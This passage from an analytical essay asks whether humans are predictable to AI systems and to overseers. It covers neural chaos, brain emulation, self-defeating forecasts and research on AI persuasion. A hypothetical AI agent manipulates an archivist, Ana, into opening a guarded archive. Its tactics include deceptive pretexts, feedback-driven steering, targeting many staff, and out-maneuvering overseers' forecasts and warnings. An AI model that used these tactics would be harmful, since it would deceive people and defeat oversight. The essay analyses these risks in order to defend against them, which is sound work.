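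It is also unclear how much of the apparent noise is random. Neurons respond differently each time an animal sees the same thing. According to *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, this variation may be irreducible, or it may reflect hidden states and movements that the experimenter didn't measure. In monkeys, for example, some of the variation in the visual cortex disappears when researchers minimise tiny eye movements. Irregular firing can also come from a system with no randomness of its own. The output neurons in the model in *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory* follow fixed rules, yet their spikes look random and come at different times in each trial.

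The noise ceiling depends on what a forecaster can measure. Better instruments might reveal Ana's hidden states, but no realistic instrument could track the thermal motion of molecules in her brain.

### From unpredictable neurons to predictable decisions

Ana's decision might be predictable even if nobody can predict when any particular neuron in her brain will fire. The decision could depend on the total activity of many neurons, which can be much easier to predict. If 10,000 neurons each have a 30% chance of firing in some short period, and they fire independently, the number that fire will average 3,000, with a standard deviation of about 46, or 1.5% of the average.

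Neurons don't fire independently, however. For n neurons that each fire with probability q, and an average correlation c between any two of them, the variance of the total is

n × q × (1 − q) × [1 + (n − 1) × c]

Ribeiro and colleagues found that, at rest, the spike counts of a target neuron and those of the cells around it had an average correlation of about 0.05. With c = 0.05 in the formula, the standard deviation rises from 46 to about 1,000. Averaging over more neurons would barely help, because it removes only the noise that the cells don't share. But a forecaster has the best chance of measuring shared variation. If the firing of 10,000 cells rises and falls together because Ana is tired, an EEG or even a glance at her might reveal it.

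Averaging over time can work in a similar way. In the model that RIKEN describes, a chaotic network receives information about where an object might be, and each neuron stands for one direction. The neurons fire in an irregular order, but over time each fires about in proportion to the probability that its direction is correct. A brain built like this could give well-judged answers if it had time to average. If it had to act on the first neuron to fire, each choice would be unpredictable, although the long-run frequencies of its choices would still be predictable.

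Many systems also return to a particular state or pattern of motion, called an *attractor*, after a small disturbance. A simple model of Ana's decision has two attractors, "grant" and "refuse", like two valleys with a ridge between them. A message puts a ball somewhere on the slope, noise moves it a little, and it rolls into one of the valleys. A tiny disturbance can change which valley it reaches only if the ball is near the ridge.

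Noise makes a decision unpredictable only when the decision is close. We can measure how close it is by the ball's average distance from the ridge, in standard deviations of the noise. Ana grants 30% of warm requests from strangers, so if the noise follows a bell curve, such a request puts the ball on average about half a standard deviation on the "refuse" side. With the same noise in her brain, a message that put the ball 2.3 standard deviations on the "grant" side would succeed 99% of the time.

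Sensory input may also remove some accumulated uncertainty. *Intrinsic electrical properties of mammalian neurons and CNS function* reports that a stimulus strong enough to make cells in the inferior olive fire resets their rhythm to the same point, whatever point it had reached before. A forecaster who had lost track of the rhythm could start again from there. Nautilus reports that the firing of neurons becomes less variable when a stimulus appears, across many species and brain areas. So Ana's brain may be more predictable just after she opens a message than it was while her mind was wandering, but it could become less predictable again as she considers what to do.

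More complicated kinds of chaos limit even statistical predictions. A *multistable* system has several long-term patterns of behaviour, and its starting state determines which one it settles into. In a *non-stationary* system, the statistics change over time. Suppose Ana has relaxed days, on which she grants 50% of warm requests from strangers, and wary days, on which she grants 10%. If the two are equally common, she grants 30% overall. A forecaster who can't tell which kind of day it is will still get the long-run average right. But if the share of wary days changes unpredictably from month to month, last year's 30% is of little use for predicting next month's rate.

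AI Impacts cites experiments in which small groups of neurons switched rapidly between two chaotic states with different statistics. Nobody knows whether anything like this governs human decisions. The best evidence against frequent, drastic shifts is that much of what people do is quite regular. For instance, the survey answers that the digital twins in the last section tried to match were fairly stable over two weeks. So even if neural chaos makes some of Ana's decisions unpredictable, it must leave much of her behaviour unaffected.

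### Replies to Heninger and Johnson

Some readers of Heninger and Johnson's essay on the forum LessWrong thought it proved something nobody doubted. One wrote that chaos might well prevent anyone from forecasting a specific person's exact thoughts hours or days ahead, but that it would be crazy to expect such a forecast anyway. The same reader argued that chaos can't be essential to human abilities. In this reader's view, the brain must have reliable ways of learning about the world, because people can travel to the moon and survive in Antarctica, and a random number generator could supply whatever chaos adds to them.

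That is a good reply to the idea that chaos makes human-level AI hard to build, but it doesn't help predict what Ana will do. A random number generator can make a simulated Ana hesitate about as often as the real one does, but not on the same occasions.

In *You can't predict a game of pinball*, Heninger argued that a player who can't predict the ball can't plan a strategy that works consistently. A critic replied in the discussion that the 12-bounce limit on prediction doesn't show how well someone can play. Professionals catch the ball with the flippers and send it up ramps that return it to them, so it rarely enters the chaotic part of the table. Heninger says this himself in a footnote. Another reader quoted a claim that professionals can play for days without losing a ball.

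The critic is right that the calculation doesn't limit a player's score, but it does limit how well a spectator can predict where the ball will go after someone else has sent it into the bumpers. Ana's overseers are like the spectator, because the agent chooses the message. But an agent that wants a reliable result would avoid messages whose effects depend on chaos, much as a professional player avoids the bumpers. Overseers with an equally good model could then usually predict the effects of the messages it preferred.

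Other readers disagreed about whether chaos is a fact about the world or about the observer. A coin toss is random to a person but may be predictable to a robot with a high-speed camera, so what looks like chaos to humans might not to a superintelligence. One reader countered that even perfect knowledge of the rules doesn't help without perfect knowledge of the starting state. Both points are sound, and the growth law accounts for both. A better observer has a smaller d(0) and can predict further ahead, but only by a few Lyapunov times.

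One reader defended the wider idea that lack of information limits intelligence, using an example with invented numbers. If the documents on a medical question support any estimate from 30% to 70%, a superintelligence might combine them all and narrow the range to between 56% and 68%, but it would need new measurements to go further. A critic answered that nobody knows where the limit lies in any real field. Still, lack of information limits an agent that knows Ana only from her letters, whether or not her brain is chaotic.

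Several replies were more about influence than prediction: frequent small corrections can steer a chaotic system, and ordinary people manipulate each other without detailed forecasts.

### Models of whole brains

The most ambitious way to predict Ana would be to emulate her brain. Biologists have made a lot of progress in mapping the wiring of smaller brains. In 1986 they published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing roughly 200,000 cells and half a billion connections. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and nobody has mapped a whole one in this detail.

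These maps have already been useful for prediction. Researchers turned the fly's wiring into a simulation of simplified neurons and used it to correctly identify cells involved in feeding and grooming. The MICrONS researchers also recorded the activity of tens of thousands of the neurons in their sample and trained an artificial network that could predict their responses to new videos. Both achievements fall far short of reproducing everything an animal does.

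A wiring map also leaves a lot out. The neuroscientist Eve Marder, cited in Nautilus, argues that such a map alone won't get researchers very far because the circuits are so complex. Working connections between neurons can appear and disappear within milliseconds, and some cells seem to change what they respond to over time.

Instruments that measure a brain's current state are even further from what an emulation of Ana would need. Ribeiro and colleagues' microscope took a picture every 22 milliseconds of a patch of mouse brain less than half a millimetre wide. The mice's neurons carried added proteins that made their activity visible and let light trigger it. Several Lyapunov times of the length reported for the inferior olive could pass between two pictures.

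How much this matters depends on what the emulation is for. An emulation of a typical person only has to behave as some possible human would. Chaos does little to prevent that, because two real people would also behave differently. Ribeiro and colleagues' simulation takes the same approach on a small scale, using 90,000 identical units to reproduce how activity spreads in mouse cortex in general, without representing any particular mouse. A good emulation of this kind could help overseers find weaknesses that most people share, but it would be a poor guide to how Ana differs from everyone else.

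An emulation of Ana herself would also need her memories and habits, so its makers would have to know how strong the connections in her brain are, as well as where they run. Even an accurate emulation would not predict what she will do this afternoon, because a slight error in its starting state would make it diverge from the real Ana, perhaps within seconds. It might then grant a request that she refuses.

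The overseers may not need the emulation to do better than that, because they only want the probability P(Y | do(m)). They could run the emulation 1,000 times with the same message and slightly different starting states and noise. Chaos would make every run different, but the average would still be usable. If the emulation granted access in 300 runs, their estimate would be 30%, with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points.

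The average would be wrong if the runs started from the wrong kind of state. If the overseers scanned Ana on a relaxed day, her emulation might grant 50% of warm requests in every batch of runs, while the real Ana would grant 10% on a wary day. More runs would make the overseers more confident of the wrong number. To avoid this, they would have to find out what sort of day she was having, but they wouldn't have to measure her neurons a billion times more precisely.

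The simplified neurons that Heninger and Johnson worry about may be good enough for this purpose. If a real neuron behaves irregularly but with stable statistics, the emulation can replace the irregularities with random numbers and still give the right probabilities. But if the neuron's statistics shift in ways that depend on finer details, a fixed random number generator will give the wrong probabilities. We need experiments on brains, not just chaos theory, to find out which neurons are of which kind and whether the difference affects decisions like Ana's.

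## When a prediction changes what it predicts

Suppose the emulation works, and it gives Ana's overseers the correct probability, 30%, that she will grant a stranger's warm request. That figure applies to Ana before she hears it. If someone tells her that the security team expects her to give in three times out of ten, she may become more careful, which would make the figure wrong.

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls the influence of a prediction on its own target *performativity*. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and so displays it prominently, she is more likely to watch it.

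### A person determined to defy the forecast

The philosopher Michael Scriven argued that a certain kind of person is unpredictable even in principle. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, assumes three things about her:

1. She chooses rationally, and she is physically able to take any of the options.
2. She cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option she ends up with.
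3. She knows all the information the predictor is using, and she can work out what follows from it before she has to choose.

Suppose this information implied that she will choose option A. She could work that out too, and would then choose something else, so the prediction would be false. The information must therefore imply either a false prediction or none.

The person being predicted can defy the prediction even if nobody announces it. Scriven thinks this makes the case more interesting than the familiar fact that people can defy a forecast they have heard. He says that a secret prediction is still a prediction, but here the predictor can't make a true one even in secret. Expecting defiance and reversing his answer doesn't help him, because she can reproduce the reversal too and will defy whatever he finally predicts.

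Scriven uses an experiment on himself to answer the objection that people would have to do what a predictor said if he knew everything about them. A predictor who knows very little guesses aloud whether Scriven will turn his head left or right, and Scriven turns it the other way. Each guess has an even chance of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have said. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is 1 in 1,024, so Scriven has almost certainly defied at least one that did. This argument is convincing for predictions that people hear, but it doesn't show that anyone could work out an unspoken prediction in time, which the proof also needs.

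### Whether both sides can finish calculating

Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, find a gap in Scriven's argument. The predictor's failure means little if he ran out of time, so Scriven needs a predictor who can finish his calculation and a person who can finish reproducing it. But to predict what she will do, he has to work out her calculations about him, and she has to work out his calculations about her. How much time each needs therefore depends on how much calculating the other does.

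Suppose each side can finish its calculation only if it has at least one more step available than the other. If the predictor has 1,000 steps, Ana needs 1,001, but then the predictor would need 1,002, so they can't both finish. If only the predictor finishes, Ana can't find out his prediction and he gets it right. If he doesn't finish, he has to guess.

Lewis and Richardson accept that for any given predictor there could be a person who escapes him. But they see no reason to believe Scriven's stronger claim that one person could escape every possible predictor. She would be unpredictable if she could delay her choice and calculate for as long as necessary. But a predictor with the same freedom would keep calculating too, and neither would ever stop unless Scriven's hidden assumption is true after all. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* finds a related limit in computer science: every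 universal predictor is "too slow" for some tasks, including predicting its own actions.

I find the reply persuasive, and it leaves Ana with little protection. She can't emulate her own brain in her head. If avoiding prediction requires more computing power than the predictor has, she can't avoid being predicted by a superintelligent agent. But when overseers try to predict the agent, it has more computing power than they do, so Scriven's argument works in its favour.

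### Predictions a person need not accept

In *Man as a Mechanism*, the brain scientist Donald MacKay (1960) discusses how scientists can study the brain in much the same way as the heart or the lungs. He still thought that predictions of a person's choices had a peculiar status for that person. Scriven describes him as emphasizing that the person could not believe them.

Suppose a scientist examines Ana's brain and writes a note predicting that she will refuse a request at three o'clock. If Ana reads the note and believes it, her brain changes, so the prediction now rests on an out-of-date description. She could therefore be wrong to accept it, even if it would have come true had she never seen it. The scientist can try to allow for her reaction by writing a prediction that will be true if she believes it. But its truth may then depend on her believing it, so she wouldn't necessarily be mistaken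 to reject it. A bystander who reads the same note without telling her can't reject it on these grounds, because the bystander's belief doesn't affect her brain.

This requires Ana's belief to affect her choice, but she doesn't have to be rebellious or calculate anything. Reading the note certainly changes her brain, but a small change in the brain often doesn't change a decision. If a stranger waves a knife at the security camera and demands the whole archive, "Ana will not let him in" may be true whether or not she believes it. MacKay's argument is therefore strongest for close decisions and for detailed descriptions of her brain.

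### Published forecasts that come true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that published economic forecasts defeat themselves because people act on them. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied that a forecaster of prices can allow for this reaction, and Herbert Simon made the same argument about elections. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a simple version of this result.

Suppose Ana's company has a thousand archivists, and the security team is about to send each of them a warm test request from a stranger. If the team says nothing, 30% will grant it. If it publishes a forecast P, the archivists become more careful, and the share who grant the request is

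R(P) = 0.30 − 0.25 × P

If the team publishes a forecast of 30%, only 22.5% of the targets grant the request. If it publishes 22.5%, about 24.4% do. To be right, the team has to find a forecast that equals the result it produces, P = R(P). This value is called a *fixed point*, and here it is 24%, since 0.30 − 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.24.

A fixed point must exist whenever R is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps. Both the forecast and the result lie between 0 and 1. At P = 0 the result can't be below the forecast, and at P = 1 it can't be above it. As P rises from 0 to 1, a continuous R must therefore meet P somewhere. (A thousand people can only change their behaviour in steps of a tenth of a percentage point, so in practice the match may be very slightly off.)

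Now suppose that the archivists ignore any forecast below 25%, in which case 30% of them grant the request. If the forecast is 25% or more, their managers order them to phone every stranger back, and only 10% grant it. Any forecast below 25% is then too low and any other forecast is too high, so the team can't publish a correct one.

Scriven thought that elections often have a jump like this at 50%, where a forecast switches from one winner to the other. Say a candidate would get 52% of the vote, but supporters making up 4% of the electorate desert him if a forecast shows him winning. A forecast above 50% then leads to a result of 48%, and any other forecast leads to 52%, so no forecast is correct. If only 1% desert him, there is still a jump, but a forecast of 51% is correct.

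Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster has to find it. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction "turn out to be those of private predictions", meaning predictions that nobody hears. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that in their model the forecaster must also know how far people will believe the forecast. If the archivists only half believe the security team, and react half as strongly, publishing a forecast of 24% produces a result of 27%, and the correct forecast is about 26.7%. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

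Forecasters can get around jumps if they settle for being right on average. With the 25% rule, the team could publish 24.9% in three weeks out of four, chosen at random, and 25% in the other. The archivists would grant 30% of requests in the weeks with the lower forecast and 10% in the rest, which averages 25%. The forecasts would be almost exactly right on average over the year, but each week's forecast would be off by about 5 or 15 percentage points. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves more generally that a forecaster can learn from repeated trials to make randomised forecasts that agree with outcomes on average, across many groups of people, however abruptly people react. The learning methods he builds on work even against an adversary who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome.

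Perdomo also shows that a well-calibrated forecast can be of little use. Suppose Ana tosses a coin whenever she hears a forecast of 50%, and always grants the request when she hears 100%. A forecast of 50% is then perfectly calibrated but doesn't help tell which requests she will grant. A forecast of 100% is always right, because it makes her open the archive. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two ways to predict well *learning* and *steering*. If overseers rewarded a forecaster only for accuracy and let it talk to Ana, it would have an incentive to steer her.

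### Who knows the forecast

A forecast can't affect anyone if nobody learns of it or acts on it, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) goes too far in claiming that predictions are performative whenever they concern people. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, discusses a prediction in a sealed envelope, or its cryptographic equivalent, which hides a message until later and prevents anyone from changing it in the meantime. Ana can't defy the prediction unless she can work it out for herself. MacKay's argument doesn't apply either, because nobody is asking her to believe the prediction. As long as the overseers keep both the forecast and some of their evidence secret, the only remaining obstacles are ordinary ones, such as a poor model or physical noise in her brain.

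A forecast is harder to keep secret if the overseers act on it. Scriven gives the example of an insurance agent who turns down a driver because of his record. The driver realises that the agent expects him to crash, and may start to drive more carefully. Scriven also advises a predictor with secret knowledge about an opponent to use it only when there is a lot to gain, because using it reveals it to the opponent.

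If Ana does learn the forecast, the result depends on how she reacts. Scriven's argument applies if she wants above all to prove the forecast wrong. But if her chance of granting the request changes smoothly with the number she hears, at least one forecast will be correct. Scriven claims that a determined person can falsify a forecast of probabilities just as easily, by doing something (100 − r)% of the time when the forecast is r%. But under this rule, a forecast of 50% comes true. To falsify every forecast, she would need a rule with a jump, such as granting 90% of requests after any forecast of up to 50% and 10% after any higher one.

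The agent might learn which model Ana's overseers use while Ana knows nothing about their forecast. Their forecast of her response to a given message is then as accurate as before, since the agent's knowledge doesn't change her. But the agent can now look for messages on which the model is wrong. It can also tell Ana what the overseers predict she will do.

The overseers' forecasts of the agent's own choice are more likely to fail. Suppose the agent wants only to get into the archive, and can send either the emergency story, which works 55% of the time, or the warm request, which works 30%. The overseers can warn Ana about one of these messages, which cuts that message's chance of working to 10%. If they expect the emergency story and warn her about it, the agent sends the warm request. If they expect the warm request and warn her about that, it sends the emergency story. Because the agent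 switches abruptly from one message to the other, neither forecast can be correct if the agent knows what the overseers will do.

A copy of the agent would still help here. To defy the copy, the agent would have to work out its own decision before making it, so Lewis and Richardson's point about computing time counts against the agent. But a copy can't predict the result of a coin toss that the agent makes afterwards.

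### Matching pennies

In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The predictor wins if the choices match, and the other player wins if they differ. If the player chooses heads with probability q and the predictor calls heads with probability h, the predictor wins with probability

q × h + (1 − q) × (1 − h)

When the player tosses a fair coin, q is one half and the expression equals one half, whatever h is. A perfect model of the player's mind doesn't help the predictor, because the coin determines her choice. If she favours heads even slightly, say 60% of the time, a predictor who knows this can call heads every time and win 60% of the games. With n equally likely options, the predictor's chance of winning falls to 1/n, as Scriven notes.

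The predictor must be unable to foresee how the coin will land. Scriven thought people could easily invent a mental procedure no more predictable than a roulette wheel. I would not rely on that against an opponent that has studied millions of human choices, when flipping a real coin is so easy.

Ana's overseers can use the same method against the agent, but even odds would be wrong because the emergency story is the more dangerous message. They should warn her about it 69% of the time and about the warm request 31% of the time, without letting the agent know which. Either message then works about 24% of the time. If the agent always knew which warning Ana had received, it would succeed at least 30% of the time. (Overseers can randomise which AI outputs they review for much the same reason.)

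Randomising is worthwhile only when the harm comes from being predicted. If Ana tossed a coin to decide whether to let strangers in, nobody could predict her decision, but the agent's chance of getting in would rise from 30% to 50%. The guarantee also depends on her obeying the coin, and an agent that can't foresee the result might still talk her out of tossing it.

### When defiance is predictable

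Scriven considers the objection that his defiant person is easy to predict because she always does the opposite of what the predictor says. He replies that when she has many options, this only lets an observer rule one out. But Ana has only two options, to grant or refuse. If she always defies the predictions she hears, the agent can tell her that it expects her to refuse, and she will let it in. Even if she defied them only 60% of the time, telling her this would double the agent's chance of getting in.

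In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Oldhand warns about stubborn beliefs, and Soberskeptic responds by defending one. Soberskeptic says that Oldhand obviously doesn't want him to think talking to a superintelligence is safe, but that he has concluded it is anyway. The exchange shows how someone who knows the rule behind a person's defiance can use it to control them. It is not evidence that an AI could do this to anyone, because Yudkowsky wrote both parts.

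Ana might try to defy what the agent wants instead of what it says. The agent would then have to mislead her about what it wants, she would have to allow for that, and so on. This is Lewis and Richardson's contest again, and the agent can probably keep it up longer than she can.

Ana would do better not to try to surprise the agent. Scriven's proof covers only people who care more about surprising the predictor than about anything else at stake, and an archivist with that priority should not be guarding an archive. If Ana refused every stranger, whatever the message, everyone could predict her perfectly, but the agent would gain nothing from the prediction.

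## Influencing people without predicting them exactly

An agent can sometimes influence people without being able to predict them. Few archivists, for example, would refuse every stranger. Salespeople and confidence tricksters influence people this way all the time. They watch how someone reacts and adjust, use lines that work on most people in most moods, and move on to the next person when one says no.

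### Correcting course from replies

Suppose Ana's trust in the agent is a number from 0 to 100, and the agent wants to raise it from 20 to 70 with ten messages. It expects each message to add 5 points, but the real effect varies unpredictably, with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the agent writes all ten messages in advance, the errors accumulate to a standard deviation of 4 × √10, or about 13 points. If it can tell from each reply how much Ana trusts it, it can adjust the next message to make up for the last error. Only the tenth message's error then remains, with a standard deviation of 4 points, even though the agent is no better at predicting her response to any one message.

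The same method works on chaotic systems. Under the earlier rule of doubling a number and dropping any whole part, a number that starts at exactly 1/3 alternates between 1/3 and 2/3 forever. If it starts a thousandth away from 1/3, the error doubles at every step and reaches about a half after nine steps. But a controller that can measure the number to within a thousandth at each step and nudge it back can keep the pattern going indefinitely. The error never exceeds two thousandths before the next correction, so the nudges need to be at most three thousandths.

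AI Impacts gives two conditions for steering a chaotic system like this. The controller's signals must be the same kind of thing as the disturbances that the chaos amplifies, and they must arrive faster than the Lyapunov time, before an error grows too large to correct.

Conversation meets neither condition for controlling everything that happens in a brain. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people typically exchanged six rounds of messages with a persuader in 14 minutes, or one round every 140 seconds. The Lyapunov time of the brain's electrical activity during a seizure is about 0.4 seconds. At that rate, a small error would have time to double about 350 times between rounds. If chaos in the brain amplifies the random motion of molecules, a controller would also have to make corrections at that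 scale inside Ana's head, which words can't do. AI Impacts concludes that nobody could completely control a brain, which seems right.

An agent that wants to get into an archive needs far less than complete control. AI Impacts adds that if some intermediate level of the brain averages out the smallest disturbances, the uncertainty that matters comes from the person's surroundings, which someone else might control. Ana's opinion of a stranger probably changes over minutes or days, partly in response to what people tell her, including any messages from the agent. So conversation may well meet both conditions for something as slow as trust, although nobody has measured a Lyapunov time for trust. The agent also needs informative replies, because if Ana becomes suspicious and hides it, the agent will try to correct an error that doesn't exist.

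### Messages that work in many states

The agent can also pick a message whose effect doesn't depend much on things it can't observe. Take Ana's relaxed and wary days again, which are equally common. Suppose the agent could claim to need a file for a routine audit instead of sending the warm request:

| | Relaxed day | Wary day | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm request | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Audit request | 40% | 35% | 37.5% |

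An agent that can't tell whether Ana is relaxed or wary that day should send the audit request, which works 37.5% of the time. If it could tell, it would send the warm request on relaxed days and the audit request on wary ones, and succeed 42.5% of the time. Knowing Ana's state therefore raises its success rate by only 5 percentage points. The gain would be much larger if every message that worked well on relaxed days failed on wary ones.

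Research on political persuasion gives some idea of how much knowing about people helps in influencing them. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, describes a British experiment with more than 42,000 participants. Conversations with AI moved people's attitudes by about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Models that included more facts in their answers were more persuasive, but tailoring the answers to a person's attitudes and demographics made little difference.

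The evidence on tailoring is mixed, however. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, cite another experiment in which AI messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than general ones. They suggest that the results may differ because the researchers tailored their messages differently. A few facts about someone's age and politics describe her much more coarsely than a detailed causal model would, so these results don't show how much an agent could gain from such a model.

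### Trying many people

Suppose 500 archivists each have a key to the same archive, and each independently has a 1% chance of granting the agent's request. The chance that they all refuse is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so the agent has about a 99.3% chance of getting in. Overseers who predicted that every archivist would refuse would be right about 99% of the archivists on average, even though the agent would almost certainly get in.

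AI systems are well suited to this approach. *Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that they don't get tired, can write many candidate messages and send the most promising one, and can adjust what they tell one person based on how others have responded.

The 99.3% figure assumes that the archivists' decisions are independent, and they often won't be. Suppose the agent uses the audit story, and there is a 10% chance that a real audit is under way. Each archivist has a 10% chance of believing the story during an audit and no chance otherwise. Each archivist still has a 1% chance of granting the request overall, but the agent's chance of at least one success falls from 99.3% to 10%.

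Archivists also talk to each other. If each refusal carries a 5% chance that someone warns the whole company, and no one grants the request after the warning, the agent has only a 17% chance of succeeding.

Repeated attempts on one person are even less likely to be independent. If Ana grants one request in a hundred more or less at random, the agent will eventually succeed if it keeps asking. But a 1% success rate could also mean that one archivist in a hundred always says yes and the others never do. If Ana is one of the others, asking her a thousand times will achieve nothing. A lack of independence can also help the agent, because it may learn from 499 refusals what to say to the last archivist.

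Having many targets helps an agent most when it needs only one success. If it needed half of the 500 archivists to agree, it would have almost no chance, since it could expect only about five to do so.

### Steering choices with a learned model

Even a rough model of people can make them easier to steer. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a small neural network to predict people's choices from records of ordinary play in a simple game. They then trained a second network, the *adversary*, to steer the first network's choices. The adversary learned by trial and error, which would have taken far too long with real people. They then tested it on new participants.

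In one game, people chose 100 times between two squares and earned a cent whenever their choice paid off. Before each choice, an adversary decided whether each square would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, but its goal was to make people prefer one of them, the target. The 157 people who played against it chose the target 70% of the time. The adversary did this mainly by placing the other square's rewards on turns when people were unlikely to choose it, so they seldom saw those rewards.

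The adversary did slightly better against the model it had trained on, which chose the target 76% of the time. Training against a model that had learned from people also mattered. When Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against a standard learning algorithm and tried it on their model of people, the model chose the target only 58% of the time.

In a second task, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary chose the order of the symbols without receiving any information about the person's responses. People made an average of 11.7 errors in 350 turns, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary achieved this modest increase by using tendencies that people share. For example, it put more of the rare symbols near the end, when people tend to make more mistakes.

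The third task was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, a person received 20 units of money and could invest some of it. The experimenters tripled the investment and passed it to the adversary, which decided how much to give back. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that made repayments at random. Another adversary, trained to make the two players' earnings equal, produced fairer results.

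These adversaries controlled people's rewards or the order of events and never had to convince anyone. The people chose among only a few actions, with a few cents at stake. Dezfouli and colleagues also warn that an adversary may push people into situations absent from the model's training data, where the model will predict poorly. Ana's overseers had the same problem with unusual messages, and here it limits the agent too, at least until the agent can test its ideas on real people.

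A learned model may not be necessary. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* announced a competition to steer people in the game with two squares, under the same limit of 25 rewards per square. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) won with an algorithm they describe in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. They guessed that people are attracted to regular patterns, so their algorithm gave rewards on the target square in an easy-to-follow pattern. If the person tried the other square, the pattern stopped and resumed only after she had gone back to the target for a while. People chose the target 69.8% of the time, about the same as with Dezfouli's adversary.

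The two versions of this algorithm beat the best entry that had fixed all its rewards in advance by about 5 percentage points. That gap roughly indicates how much feedback helps in this game, although the entries also differed in other ways. Individual results varied widely around the average, with some people choosing the target almost every time and others showing little preference.

### Changing what people see

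Experiments with pictures show more clearly how a model can reveal weaknesses that ordinary tests miss. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered photographs of animals using image classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples. They kept the changes to each picture so small that random changes of the same total size hardly affect people's answers. People saw each altered picture for a fifth of a second and then chose which of nine kinds of animal it showed.

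At the largest permitted change, about 90% of the answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people reported seeing it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for random guessing. An ordinary classifier was useless for finding such changes. The robust classifiers were apparently close enough to human vision that searching them found changes that also worked on people, although people needed about twice as much change as the classifiers did. Anyone who had tested people only with random changes would have concluded that changes this small were safe.

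Smaller changes have much smaller effects. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports an early version of the effect in people who saw pictures only briefly. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered versions of the same picture side by side, for as long as they liked, and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. No pixel differed from the original by more than 16 brightness levels out of 255. People's choices matched the networks' classifications about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

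Some vision researchers think such results reveal little about human weaknesses. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) argues that there are no known adversarial examples for human vision in the proper sense, only pictures that are hard, ambiguous or illusory. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that when people labelled images that fool networks, their agreement with the networks fell to near chance under careful controls.

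That study used images made to fool machines, so it doesn't contradict the finding that a better model can help someone change what humans see. The argument about definitions is stronger. The altered pictures often contain recognisable features of the target animal, so a person who reports a bird may be describing what is now in the picture. But an agent that wants her to report a bird has succeeded even if her report is accurate.

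Writing a letter that gets Ana to open the archive would be much harder than making these pictures. The pictures' effect lasts for one glance, and nothing is at stake. The search for altered pictures also relies on tiny changes to pixels, whereas words can't change by tiny amounts. Above all, the models of people's responses to text described earlier are much less accurate than these models of vision.

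### Persuasion by conversation

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments on persuasion by text, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with one of ten policy proposals, chatted with a persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. The researchers instructed the AI models, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, to persuade people by giving them information.

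The human persuaders were unusually well prepared. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten proposals, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. The table gives the average shift towards the persuader's position on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

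| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI with human speed and message length | About 10 |
| AI without these limits | About 13 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They then used more facts, but were only slightly more persuasive, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Of the people who had opposed the proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

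The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. They assigned this limit at random, so the result is good evidence that the length or speed of the AI's replies caused its advantage.

The evidence that facts cause the persuasion is weaker, because the limits that cut checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation also reduced the number of words and the speed. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in average effect. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%, and people could barely tell when a persuader was giving them false information.

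Hackenburg and colleagues offer several possible explanations. Each claim may add a little, or people may take many arguments as a sign of a strong case. A longer list is also more likely to include the argument that a given person finds most convincing. In that case, the AI wouldn't have to know in advance which argument would work, because it could try many in one conversation.

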